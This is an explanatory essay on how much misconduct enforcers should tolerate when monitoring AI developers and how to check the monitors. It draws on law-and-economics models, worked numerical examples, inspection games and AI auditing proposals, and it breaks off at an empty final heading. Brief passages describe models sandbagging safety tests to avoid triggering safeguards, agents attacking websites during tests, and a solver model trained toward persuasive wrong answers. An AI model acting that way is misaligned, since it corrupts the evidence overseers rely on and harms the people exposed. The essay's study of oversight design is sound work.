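# How much misconduct to tolerate when monitoring AI developers is costly, and how to check the monitors

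## What is being monitored, by whom, and why is it costly?

The economics of law enforcement studies how much a society should spend on finding people who break its rules, and how heavily it should punish those it finds. Jeremy Bentham worked on the problem in 1789, but economists then mostly left it alone until 1968, when Gary Becker published the essay that the modern theory developed from, according to Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008). The field usually studies tax auditors, safety inspectors and the police. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI), where lawmakers and companies have turned to outside auditors. California's governor signed two laws on such auditors in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

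Some rules can be enforced without a paid monitor. A customer whose supplier breaks a contract knows whom to sue, so most enforcement happens through private lawsuits. But people harmed by a breach of an environmental or safety rule often cannot tell who harmed them, so a monitor has to look for violations. AI developers are also hard to watch from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

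### Three parties

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains the basic arrangement with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to check the till, so she hires Bob to count the money every night and tell her if it does not match the bills. Ann is the principal, the party Bob checks for. Bob is the monitor, and the staff who handle the cash are the monitored party.

Ann cannot see whether Bob counted the cash. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without opening the till, and a bonus for a clean count fails in the same way. A flat wage removes his reason to lie, but also his reason to count. Under Rahman's remedy, Ann secretly removes cash on some nights and pays Bob only for a correct report. Airport baggage screeners are also hard to monitor, since only they know whether they are studying the X-ray image or daydreaming.

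In AI the principal is the public, or the legislature acting for it, and the monitored party is usually a company. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which Brundage and colleagues define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. It makes claims about its own safety, for instance that it tested a model for the ability to help with cyberattacks and found nothing alarming. An auditor of such a company has a job quite close to Bob's. The auditor uses non-public information to check whether the claims are true and whether the company follows its own policies and outside standards. That can mean rerunning a sample of the company's tests, interviewing staff, or confirming that the model being examined is the one customers get. Misconduct could be misreporting a test result, for instance by running a test ten times and publishing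 only the three flattering runs. Unlike Bob, who isn't hired by the cashiers he monitors, evaluators sign their contracts with the companies they evaluate, as Jefferson Public Radio reports.

An inspector of computing power monitors chips, because large-scale AI development uses thousands of specialised chips for months, which is difficult to hide completely. Under the kind of rule that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes, a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones at large scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into checking that declared uses of the chips are what the operator claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The typical violation is an undeclared training run. An inspector might catch it while it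 is running or find the false declaration afterwards, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats these as separate jobs with separate tools. Some of the work is mundane, such as confirming where exported chips are. For this, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes reading serial numbers off a random sample and comparing them with the inventory. The more ambitious schemes, which would hold rival states to an agreement, rely on many technologies that nobody has yet built or stress-tested.

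A public regulator can do this checking itself or leave it to private firms and supervise them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found both patterns. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. A regulator may also have powers that a private auditor lacks, such as fining a company or blocking a release. The misconduct it looks for could be a skipped safeguard, such as a company launching without the filter for dangerous biology questions that it had bound itself to use.

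### Violations, mistakes and misbehaving models

Misconduct, or a violation, means a breach of a rule or a binding safety commitment by the party under scrutiny. Many things that go wrong at an AI company are not deliberate violations, and an outsider cannot always tell which ones are.

Financial auditors distinguish error, an unintentional misstatement, from fraud, which is intentional deception, and Brundage and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. A wrong figure in a safety report looks the same in either case. If an engineer relaxes a filter setting the week after an audit, the auditor's conclusion may become false although nobody lied. By contrast, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a clearly intentional deception, in which a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

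An honest error can still break a rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under fault-based liability it pays only if its conduct fell short of a proper standard. Polinsky and Shavell observe that fault is harder to administer because the enforcer has to know both what proper conduct would have been and what the defendant did. Those are hard to establish for a technology whose standards of care are unsettled.

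AI adds a complication that a restaurant does not have, since the model itself can do something that nobody at the company wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. Episodes like these can do serious harm without being misconduct by the developer, but they become misconduct if the developer skipped a required containment measure or concealed what happened. In a similar, older example from Polinsky and Shavell, an enforcer can penalise a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or wait and penalise the spill. The skipped safeguard corresponds to the tank and the model's behaviour to the spill.

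A model can also corrupt the evidence by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This can keep its score below the level that triggers safety measures. The company could then report a wrong result in good faith. An auditor who discovers the discrepancy still has to work out whether the company lied or was also misled.

### What it costs to look

Becker reported that public spending on police and courts in the United States came to more than $3 billion in 1965, and averaged about $500 per reported offence for seven major felonies. Nobody has comparable totals for AI, but Brundage and colleagues estimate prices for four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe these estimates as loose and highly uncertain.

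| Level | Length of engagement | Rough cost | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several colluding parties |
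| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that no designer of the checks foresaw |

Auditors at the two lower levels mostly catch mistakes and sloppiness. To rule out that a company is determined to deceive them, they need the two upper levels, neither of which was technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026. The cost of an audit therefore depends heavily on how dishonest the principal thinks the company might be.

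Much of the difficulty of monitoring AI developers is finding qualified people to do it. Few specialists know frontier AI well enough to audit it, and many of them hold shares in the companies. Employing these shareholders creates a conflict of interest, but excluding them could leave too few auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of employees for the work. Governments may struggle to find them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, recounts that in 2026 the US administration hired someone with experience at two leading AI companies to run its AI testing centre and fired him within days. Inspecting data centres also takes a lot of labour. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspections could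 start now, but they cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Paying for skilled auditors does not always produce a clear answer, either. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Companies also change their systems constantly, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and someone then has to pay for another audit.

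A thorough auditor may also need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets: internal code, records, and a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Auditors can work on company premises, on monitored laptops, or inside sealed computing environments that prevent the company from seeing the tests and the auditor from taking anything away. These arrangements all cost money, and some are immature. One trial of sealed environments with the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could also hinder innovation and concentrate information and power.

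Besides paying the auditor, a company that waits weeks or months for a verdict may lose ground to a rival that skipped the audit. Government checks can cause more abrupt delays. Hyperdimensional describes how, in mid-2026, the US administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and how OpenAI's GPT 5.6 then appeared to reach only a small set of American companies at the government's request. It objects less to the caution than to the lack of a standard. Officials did not seem to know what would satisfy them, so a company asking to release a model could expect to be refused.

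A monitor can also accuse the wrong party. Besides harming innocent companies, Polinsky and Shavell show, mistaken convictions weaken deterrence just as mistaken acquittals do, because a company that expects a fine even when it behaves has less to lose by misbehaving. They also discourage people from useful activities. Auditors face a risk too, since a company whose share price falls after a critical report might sue them. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where independent audits are most valuable.

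### The chance of getting caught, and the price

The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that someone discovers a violation and proves it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 essay) defines *p* as the share of offences that end in a conviction. The sanction, *f*, is what the violator then loses, such as a fine, a licence, access to a market or a large customer.

A company that cares only about its average profit compares what it would gain from a violation with *p* times *f*. If it faces a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected loss is 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. It will comply if skipping a safeguard would save $60,000, but not if skipping it would save $400,000. The $100,000 is the deterrence threshold, and violations that gain the company less than this are unprofitable. Residual misconduct is the misconduct that remains under a given policy, mostly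 violations with gains above the threshold.

An enforcer can reduce the remaining violations by raising *p*, but that requires more auditors, deeper access and longer delays. At some point, preventing another violation costs more than the harm it would do, and the violations that remain are tolerable in the economist's sense, though still unwelcome. Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished", and conceded that the phrasing was strange.

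The arithmetic also assumes that the monitor checks and reports truthfully. If half the auditors in the example sign their reports without checking anything, the 10% chance becomes 5% and the threshold drops to $50,000, even though the fine is the same and the principal still pays for every audit. Someone could check the auditors, but that person must be paid too and may have no better reason than Bob to do the counting. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who will monitor the monitor, and Rahman later took his title from their words.

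## How much misconduct should an enforcer tolerate when detection is costly?

We assume for now that every monitor is honest. Checking and punishing both cost money, so Becker wanted the enforcer to minimise the total loss from offences, which is the harm they do, minus what the offenders gain, plus the cost of catching, convicting and punishing people.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, reprinted from a 1970 essay), Stigler turned this into a budget rule. An agency should keep spending until another dollar of enforcement would prevent only a dollar of damage. One of his examples was the US Secret Service, which reported that counterfeit money had cost the public $1,658,100.75 in fiscal 1967. The agency spent perhaps $8.5 million that year on suppressing it. That isn't necessarily too much, since there might have been far more forged notes without the agents. The agency needed to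 know whether one more dollar of spending would keep another dollar of forgeries out of circulation. Stigler thought enforcement agencies had no such criterion. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, reported inspecting 12,625 plants for mislabelled furs and textiles and settling 213 cases, but these figures don't show whether it should have inspected more plants or fewer.

### The model

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, put the problem into one expression. With honest enforcers, social welfare is

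W = ∫ (g − h) s(g) dg − c(p), where the integral runs over all gains g above pf.

Here *g* is what a person or company gains by violating the rule, and *h* is the harm the violation does. The density *s(g)* describes how common each level of gain is among potential violators. The last term, *c(p)*, is the cost of detecting violators with probability *p*. Anyone who would gain less than the expected fine, *pf*, complies, so the integral starts at *pf* and adds up gain minus harm over everyone who violates. The fine doesn't appear as a cost because it only moves money from the violator to the treasury.

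The enforcer has to choose both the fine *f* and the detection probability *p*. Suppose it charges $5,000 when violators could pay $10,000. It could double the fine and halve the detection probability, leaving *pf* unchanged. Exactly the same people would violate, but the enforcer would spend less on detection. The same argument applies to any fine below the maximum, so the best fine is the violator's entire wealth. Becker had noticed that if fines could rise without limit, this reasoning would push *p* arbitrarily close to zero. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at the violator's wealth.

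With the fine at its maximum, only *p* is left to choose. Differentiating W with respect to *p* and setting the result to zero gives

(h − pf) · s(pf) · f = c′(p).

The left-hand side is the benefit of making detection slightly more likely, and the right-hand side is the cost. A small increase in *p* raises the threshold by *f* times that increase, so *s(pf)* · *f* is the rate at which people switch from violating to complying as *p* rises. Each of them spares society the harm *h* but gives up a gain of almost exactly *pf*, so the net benefit per person is *h* − *pf*.

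Better detection always costs something, so *c′(p)* is positive, and *h* − *pf* must be positive too. The threshold *pf* is therefore below the harm *h*, and some people violate the rule even though they gain less than the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain this by imagining an enforcer that has set *pf* equal to *h*. The last person it deters would have gained as much as the violation harmed others, so society loses nothing if that person violates the rule. Since less detection saves money, the enforcer should cut back at least slightly.

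### A worked example

Polinsky and Shavell's 2001 paper is mainly about how corrupt enforcers weaken deterrence, but its numerical example begins with honest enforcers. Each violation does $1,500 of harm, and potential violators' gains are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. Detecting violations with probability p costs $10,000 × p² for each potential violator, and nobody can pay a fine above $10,000.

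If detection were free, the enforcer would stop every violation that gains less than $1,500 and leave the other 25%. To find the best policy when detection is costly, put the numbers into the condition above. The density is 1/2,000 and the fine is $10,000, so

(1,500 − 10,000p) × (1/2,000) × 10,000 = 20,000p.

This gives *p* = 0.107 and a threshold of $1,071. Polinsky and Shavell searched in steps of 0.01, so they report 0.11 and $1,100. At the $1,100 threshold, 45% of people violate. The amounts below are averages per potential violator.

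| Detection probability | Threshold | Share who violate | Violators' gains minus harm | Cost of detection | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100% | −$500 | $0 | −$500 |
| 0.06 | $600 | 70% | −$140 | $36 | −$176 |
| 0.11 | $1,100 | 45% | $22.50 | $121 | −$98.50 |
| 0.15 | $1,500 | 25% | $62.50 | $225 | −$162.50 |
| 0.20 | $2,000 | 0% | $0 | $400 | −$400 |

An enforcer that reached 25% would spend another $104 on detection to gain $40 of benefit. Eliminating all violations would be almost as bad as not enforcing the rule at all. Setting the fine at its maximum also saves money on detection. With a $5,000 fine, a threshold of $1,100 would require a detection probability of 0.22 and cost $484 instead of $121.

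The figures are invented, so 45% isn't a benchmark for any real industry. It is also sensitive to the size of the harm. If the harm is *h* and everything else stays the same, the best detection probability is *h*/14,000 and the threshold is five-sevenths of *h*. At a harm of $2,000, no violator gains more than the harm done, so an enforcer with free detection would stop every violation. With costly detection, the threshold is only $1,429 and 29% still violate. At a harm of $2,400, 14% do.

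Full deterrence becomes optimal once the harm reaches $2,800. The threshold is then $2,000, the most that anyone can gain. At that point the marginal benefit of detection, ($2,800 − $2,000) × 5 = $4,000, equals its marginal cost, 20,000 × 0.20 = $4,000. The 5 is the fine multiplied by the density. Even if the harm is greater, the enforcer has no reason to raise *p* further, because everyone is already deterred.

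So zero tolerance can be the right policy even when judged strictly by costs and benefits. But in this example, that result requires the expected fine to be able to reach the largest possible gain. In Polinsky and Shavell's general model, gains have no upper limit, so some people always stand to gain more than the largest possible fine and will commit the violation even if detection is certain.

### Should the violator's gain count?

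Becker subtracted offenders' gains from the harm they caused. Stigler objected, asking what evidence there was that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. Polinsky and Shavell count the gains, but acknowledge in their 2005 survey that leaving them out would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

In the numerical example, leaving out violators' gains makes full deterrence optimal even at the original harm of $1,500. Each person who complies now saves society the full $1,500, so the marginal benefit of detection is 1,500 × 5 = $7,500. The marginal cost is only $4,000 even at *p* = 0.20, so the enforcer should leave no violations. The harm at which full deterrence becomes optimal drops from $2,800 to $800. Below $800, the cost of detection justifies some tolerance. With a harm of $500, for example, the enforcer would leave 37.5% of people violating.

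How much an enforcer should tolerate when a company breaks a safety rule probably depends on where the company's gain comes from. A developer that skips a redundant test frees its engineers for other work, which benefits society as well as the company. If it misreports a test result and wins a contract from a more careful rival, most of its gain is the rival's loss. Counting that gain as a benefit to society would make the violation look far less damaging than it is.

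### Reasons to fine less than the maximum

The argument for maximum fines also assumes that people care only about their average losses, but many would pay to avoid a small chance of ruin. For someone with $10,000 whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, an 11% chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of $2,079, although the average loss is only $1,100. The additional $979 of harm brings nobody else any money, so the fine is no longer a costless transfer.

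Risk-averse people are also easier to deter. For the same person, a 5.7% chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of $1,100. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when people are risk averse, the best fine is generally below the maximum, and the enforcer should check more often to make up for the lower fine. Their 2001 paper suggests that the right fine for speeding could be several hundred dollars, even though much higher fines are feasible.

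Becker thought that many criminals liked risk. He cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the likelihood of conviction usually affected offending more than the severity of the punishment did. If violators respond this way, an enforcer that replaces inspections with harsher fines will lose some deterrence. Large companies may behave differently from both burglars and cautious individuals. A rare but large fine is a greater threat to a start-up it could bankrupt than to a company with many other products.

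A second difficulty is that violators can choose how serious a violation to commit. Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Penalties need to rise with the harm so that someone already breaking the rules has a reason not to do something worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

Suppose a company could gain $1,200 from a minor violation or $1,500 from a major one, and both carry an 11% chance of a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $1,100 either way, so the company expects to net $100 from the minor violation and $400 from the major one, and it chooses the major one. If the enforcer cuts the fine for the minor violation to $5,000, the expected profit from that violation rises to $650, and the company chooses it instead. The lower fine will tempt some companies that would otherwise have complied. That may be acceptable if the major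 violation is, say, concealing a dangerous test result and the minor one is filing a report late.

Rare, severe punishment also strikes many people as unfair. In the numerical example, the fine is more than six times the harm. Of every hundred violators, 89 pay nothing and the other 11 lose everything they have. A defender of the policy could answer that all hundred faced the same odds when they decided to violate, and that any of them could have complied instead. This is less persuasive when the violation was an honest mistake, since the violator never decided to break the rules.

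Juries may share the objection. Polinsky and Shavell note that high sanctions can make juries less willing to convict and make violators work harder to avoid detection. If doubling a fine from $5,000 to $10,000 cut the chance of conviction from 22% to 11%, the expected fine would stay at $1,100 and the increase would deter no more violations. An AI company facing a ruinous penalty would likewise have more reason to hide internal records from its auditor.

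### Undetected and permitted

A tolerated violation is still unlawful. The enforcer in the example expects 45% of people to break the rule, but still fines every violator it catches. If it announced that the rule no longer applied, the threshold would fall to zero and everyone would violate, raising the average loss from about $98 to $500.

An enforcer sets its tolerance for misconduct by deciding how hard to look, before it knows who the violators are. If a whistleblower then hands over proof of a violation, detection has cost almost nothing and is no longer a reason to tolerate that violation. The enforcer may still have to pay to prepare and prosecute the case. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, show that the best fine rises to reflect costs like these, which grow with the number of violators.

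The 45% also includes two groups that deserve different treatment. The first, 25% of all potential violators, gain more than the $1,500 of harm they cause. If their gains count, society is better off when they violate, and the fine works rather like a price. A legislature that accepted this could permit their conduct through a fault-based rule that penalises only those who gain less than the harm. The enforcer would then have to measure each violator's gain, which would be hard when the gain is a company's internal savings. The other 20% gain between $1,100 and $1,500, which is less than the harm they cause. The only reason to tolerate their violations is that stopping them would cost too much.

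Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that when people can choose among more and less harmful acts, the enforcer should legalise a range of very minor ones. For the less harmful acts that remain illegal, expected penalties should rise more slowly than the harm.

Stigler says voters who don't consider ordinary speeding serious can also keep the law against it but cut the enforcement budget. He saw this as useful flexibility, because a budget is easier to adjust than a statute. But it means a low detection rate isn't evidence that anyone has weighed the cost of enforcement against the harm from violations.

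Polinsky and Shavell suspect that enforcement is often too weak. US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995, and the usual penalty was 20% of the underpayment. A taxpayer could therefore expect to pay about two cents for each dollar wrongly withheld. They also cite a study in which monetary sanctions on corporations averaged only 33% of the harm, though that figure leaves out restitution and private lawsuits. They would raise deterrence in many areas, even though the optimal amount of misconduct may be above zero.

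### When monitoring gets cheaper

When detection costs less, less misconduct is worth tolerating. The table below varies only the cost of detection in the numerical example, keeping the harm at $1,500 except in the last column. It uses exact optimal values, so the first row differs slightly from Polinsky and Shavell's rounded result.

| Cost of detection | Best detection probability | Threshold | Share who violate | Harm at which full deterrence becomes optimal |
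|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 × p² | 0.107 | $1,071 | 46% | $2,800 |
| $5,000 × p² | 0.125 | $1,250 | 38% | $2,400 |
| $1,000 × p² | 0.144 | $1,442 | 28% | $2,080 |
| Free | 0.150 | $1,500 | 25% | $2,000 |

When the cost of auditing halves, the enforcer catches a larger share of violators and still spends less, $78 instead of $115 per potential violator. A policy that was sensible when auditing was expensive can become too lenient even if the harm stays the same.

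AI itself might bring costs down. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that future AI systems will do much of the work that regulation requires of companies. These systems could run safety evaluations, monitor for incidents, file transparency reports and do some red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), for which some developers already use AI. They are more cautious about other tasks, since software agents can't physically guard a data centre and some forms of red-teaming need people. Automation also wouldn't shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a six-month wait before developers could distribute a model's weights.

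Most of these savings go to the regulated company rather than the enforcer, but they also affect deterrence, because a company's gain from a violation is often the compliance cost it avoids. If automation halved every gain in the numerical example, none would exceed $1,000. A detection probability of 0.10 would then deter everyone, at a cost of $100 per potential violator, and full deterrence would be optimal even though detection was no cheaper than before. The effect would be weaker for a developer that breaks a rule to release a model before its rivals, because cheaper paperwork does little to reduce the gain from releasing first.

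It is uncertain how far automation will reduce the cost of compliance. The law professor Paul Ohm has argued that it will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero, while O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain. They also discuss rewards for companies that use approved compliance software, such as less frequent or less invasive inspections. A company that fed the software misleading information would lose these rewards, but only if someone discovered it, so the enforcer would still have to do some checking.

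O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", which delays a regulation until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In one illustrative version, the regulation would take effect only once a tool could identify which models the law covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation. The delay protects small companies from a rule they can't yet afford to follow. Until the trigger is met, though, the conduct is permitted, so the expected fine is zero even if the conduct is detected. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the software does.

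## Why do violations persist under random audits, and what reduces them?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the enforcer picks a detection probability and sticks to it. A real monitor has to decide repeatedly whether the next inspection is worth its cost, and the answer depends on how many violations it expects to find. Game theorists study this decision with the inspection game, in which a company decides whether to violate a rule while a monitor decides whether to pay for an inspection.

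### The inspection game

The company gains *g* from a violation and loses *F* if the monitor inspects. An inspection costs the monitor *c*, and catching a violator is worth *b* to it, perhaps as a bonus or a bigger budget. Assume that an inspection always exposes a violation, that *F* is larger than *g*, and that *b* is larger than *c*. The table below shows the payoffs when *g* = 2, *F* = 10, *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, with the company's payoff first in each cell.

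| | Monitor inspects | Monitor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | −8, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Company complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither the company nor the monitor can settle on one choice. If the company always complies, inspections are a waste and the monitor stops making them. The company then has an incentive to violate, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares this to a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses and the kicker wants the opposite, so both have to be unpredictable.

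If the monitor inspects with probability *q*, a violation earns the company *g* − *qF* on average, and compliance earns it nothing. The company will sometimes violate and sometimes comply only if both earn the same on average, so *q* = *g*/*F* = 2/10, or 20%. If companies violate with probability *v*, an inspection earns the monitor *vb* − *c* on average. The monitor is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when *v* = *c*/*b* = 1/5, also 20%. On average, then, 20 out of every 100 companies violate, and the monitor catches 4 of them.

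If the sanction doubles to 20, the inspection rate falls to 2/20, or 10%, but the violation rate is still *c*/*b*, because neither *c* nor *b* has changed. Twenty companies in a hundred still violate, and the monitor now catches only two. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, derived this paradox of penalties from a game between criminals and the police. The higher fine might deter companies at first, but as more inspections find nothing, the monitor would cut them, and violations would rise until inspecting was worthwhile again.

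Changing the monitor's own payoffs does reduce violations in this game. Either halving the cost of an inspection to 0.5 or doubling the reward for a catch to 10 lowers the violation rate to 10%, while the inspection rate stays at 20%. As Rauhut (2015) notes in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

The result depends on *b* staying the same when *F* changes. If the monitor kept the fines it collected, *b* would equal *F*, the violation rate would be 10%, and doubling the fine would halve the rate to 5%. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, defended the paradox with two more elaborate models, one in which both sides lack information about each other and one with more than two strategies. But Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical findings and found that the severity of punishment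 could affect offending. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the paradox misleading for tax evasion, because the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies a related problem, in which the principal can count only the violators a monitor catches. A low count could mean lax monitoring with many violations, or strict monitoring with few. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, gains from violating are spread evenly up to $2,000 and the fine is $10,000. A detection probability of 5% leaves 75% of people violating and one of 15% leaves 25%, yet both produce 3.75 catches per hundred people. A monitor that dislikes the work will choose 5%, and the principal can't tell. The highest detection probability the principal can get from such a monitor is 10%, where catches peak. If violators could pay a $20,000 fine, catches would peak at 5%,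 so the larger fine would deter no more people. The paper shows that in other cases a larger expected punishment can reduce deterrence.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) suggested that the paradox could explain why many field studies find no drop in crime when punishments rise. In the laboratory, though, penalties work better than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker ran two experiments with 196 people, who first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from each other, and each potential thief had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft, so the predicted theft rate was 50% whatever the punishment. The punishment was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, with the order reversed in the second experiment.

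In equilibrium, raising the punishment would have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft unchanged. Inspections fell by less than that, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people respond to the penalty without fully working out how inspectors will respond to it. If that is right, a large company whose lawyers track inspection rates might behave closer to the equilibrium prediction than these volunteers did.

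*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred violations, in a version of the game where standard theory expects them to. The evidence on monitors is less consistent. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) put 675 people into groups of three, in which one player could take money meant for the German Red Cross. Another player, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and paid at least half the cost. Enforcers monitored more when sanctions were higher, the reverse of what the paradox predicts, but only if a person had chosen the sanction and not if a computer had drawn it at random.

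Potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection probability, and on average their guesses about that probability hardly changed with the sanction. They still took less often when the sanction was higher. Each group played only once, so enforcers never paid for round after round of monitoring that found nothing. People rarely chose the highest sanction, so the evidence on how enforcers respond to it comes from only four groups. The experiments give good reason to doubt that penalties have no effect, but less reason to think that monitors will keep looking once violations become rare.

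### Announcing the audit rate

Suppose the monitor announces that it will inspect 21% of companies whatever it finds, and the companies believe it. With a gain of 2 and a fine of 10, a violation loses money on average (2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.10), so nobody violates. If the fine is doubled, the monitor can get the same result by announcing 11%. Penalties are useful again because the inspection rate no longer depends on how many violations the monitor expects to find. As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, any company with an unusually large gain would still violate.

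*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for an inspector moving first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of audits, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help a principal that can commit. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machine unlearning, the removal of the influence of someone's data from a trained model after they ask for its deletion. In its model, an auditor that discloses how intensively it will inspect gets better value for money than one that keeps this secret, because disclosure commits the auditor, although secrecy has some informational advantages. The evidence for this is a proof and simulations, with no real regulator involved.

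Commitment is hard to keep because, if the announcement works, every audit comes back clean and the inspections look wasteful. Someone responsible for the budget will eventually ask why the agency pays for hundreds of inspections that find nothing. Skipping a few saves money immediately, and companies may take months to notice. In the example, a monitor that earns *b* only for catches loses 0.21 per company by keeping its promise, but breaks even in the original game. The benefit goes to the principal. If each violation did harm of 6, the public would lose 1.40 per company in the original equilibrium (1.20 in harm and 0.20 in inspections), but only 0.21 with commitment.

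*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) uses Boeing's 737 MAX to illustrate what can happen when oversight lapses. From the early 2000s, to save money, the US aviation regulator increasingly trusted manufacturers to certify their own aircraft. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on "grossly insufficient oversight".

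Random audits make it harder to check that the monitor is keeping its promise to inspect. A company that goes a year without an inspection can't tell whether it was lucky or the monitor has stopped looking, so the monitor can cut back without anyone noticing. For this reason, Wagner and Knoepfle find that a monitor that can't commit to future inspections does best with a predictable schedule. Companies would then notice a missed inspection and stop making an effort, so the monitor keeps inspecting to avoid that.

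In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, a fixed inspection schedule works only because effort takes time to affect compliance, so companies can't fix everything the night before. At an AI company, that delay might exist for data centre security, which takes months to improve, but not for a content filter that an engineer can switch back on in minutes. Random inspections would also cost less than predictable ones if the inspector could make a binding promise to carry them out, so Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that one body could plan the inspections and another carry them out, or that the inspector could draw a sample of sites and publish records that outsiders can verify.

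### Changing the rewards

Another way to keep a monitor checking is to adjust its rewards. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) try this with two AI models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A solver answers questions, and its training may have rewarded persuasive but wrong answers. An auditor decides whether to send an answer for a fuller check. As in the inspection game, the auditor gains reward for catching a bad answer and loses some for each audit, but it also loses reward for challenging a correct answer.

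Call that false-positive cost *a*. If a share *v* of answers are bad, an audit earns *vb* − (1 − *v*)*a* − *c* on average. Setting this to zero gives the equilibrium rate of bad answers:

*v* = (*c* + *a*) / (*b* + *a*).

The audit rate is still the gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty for getting caught. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, a false-positive cost of 1 raises the rate of bad answers from 20% to 33%, because an auditor that fears making a wrong accusation audits only when it expects more misconduct. This calculation counts every audit of a good answer as a false accusation, which is a harsh assumption for human auditors. If an auditor wrongly accused only one in ten of the innocent companies it checked, the expected cost would be 0.1 and the violation rate about 22%.

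Agarwal and colleagues point out that the two models will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they use a controller that keeps changing the rewards while both models train. In their experiment, a small language model learned to write code or abstain while a second one looked for bugs. Wrong code fell to 28.6% of all responses, compared with 59.8% under the best of the main alternatives. However, they trained only once per method, with one type of model, and on coding tasks, where automatic tests easily reveal errors. On a separate set of problems, the model abstained so often that it solved fewer than a model trained with a simple fixed reward.

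### Getting more deterrence from few audits

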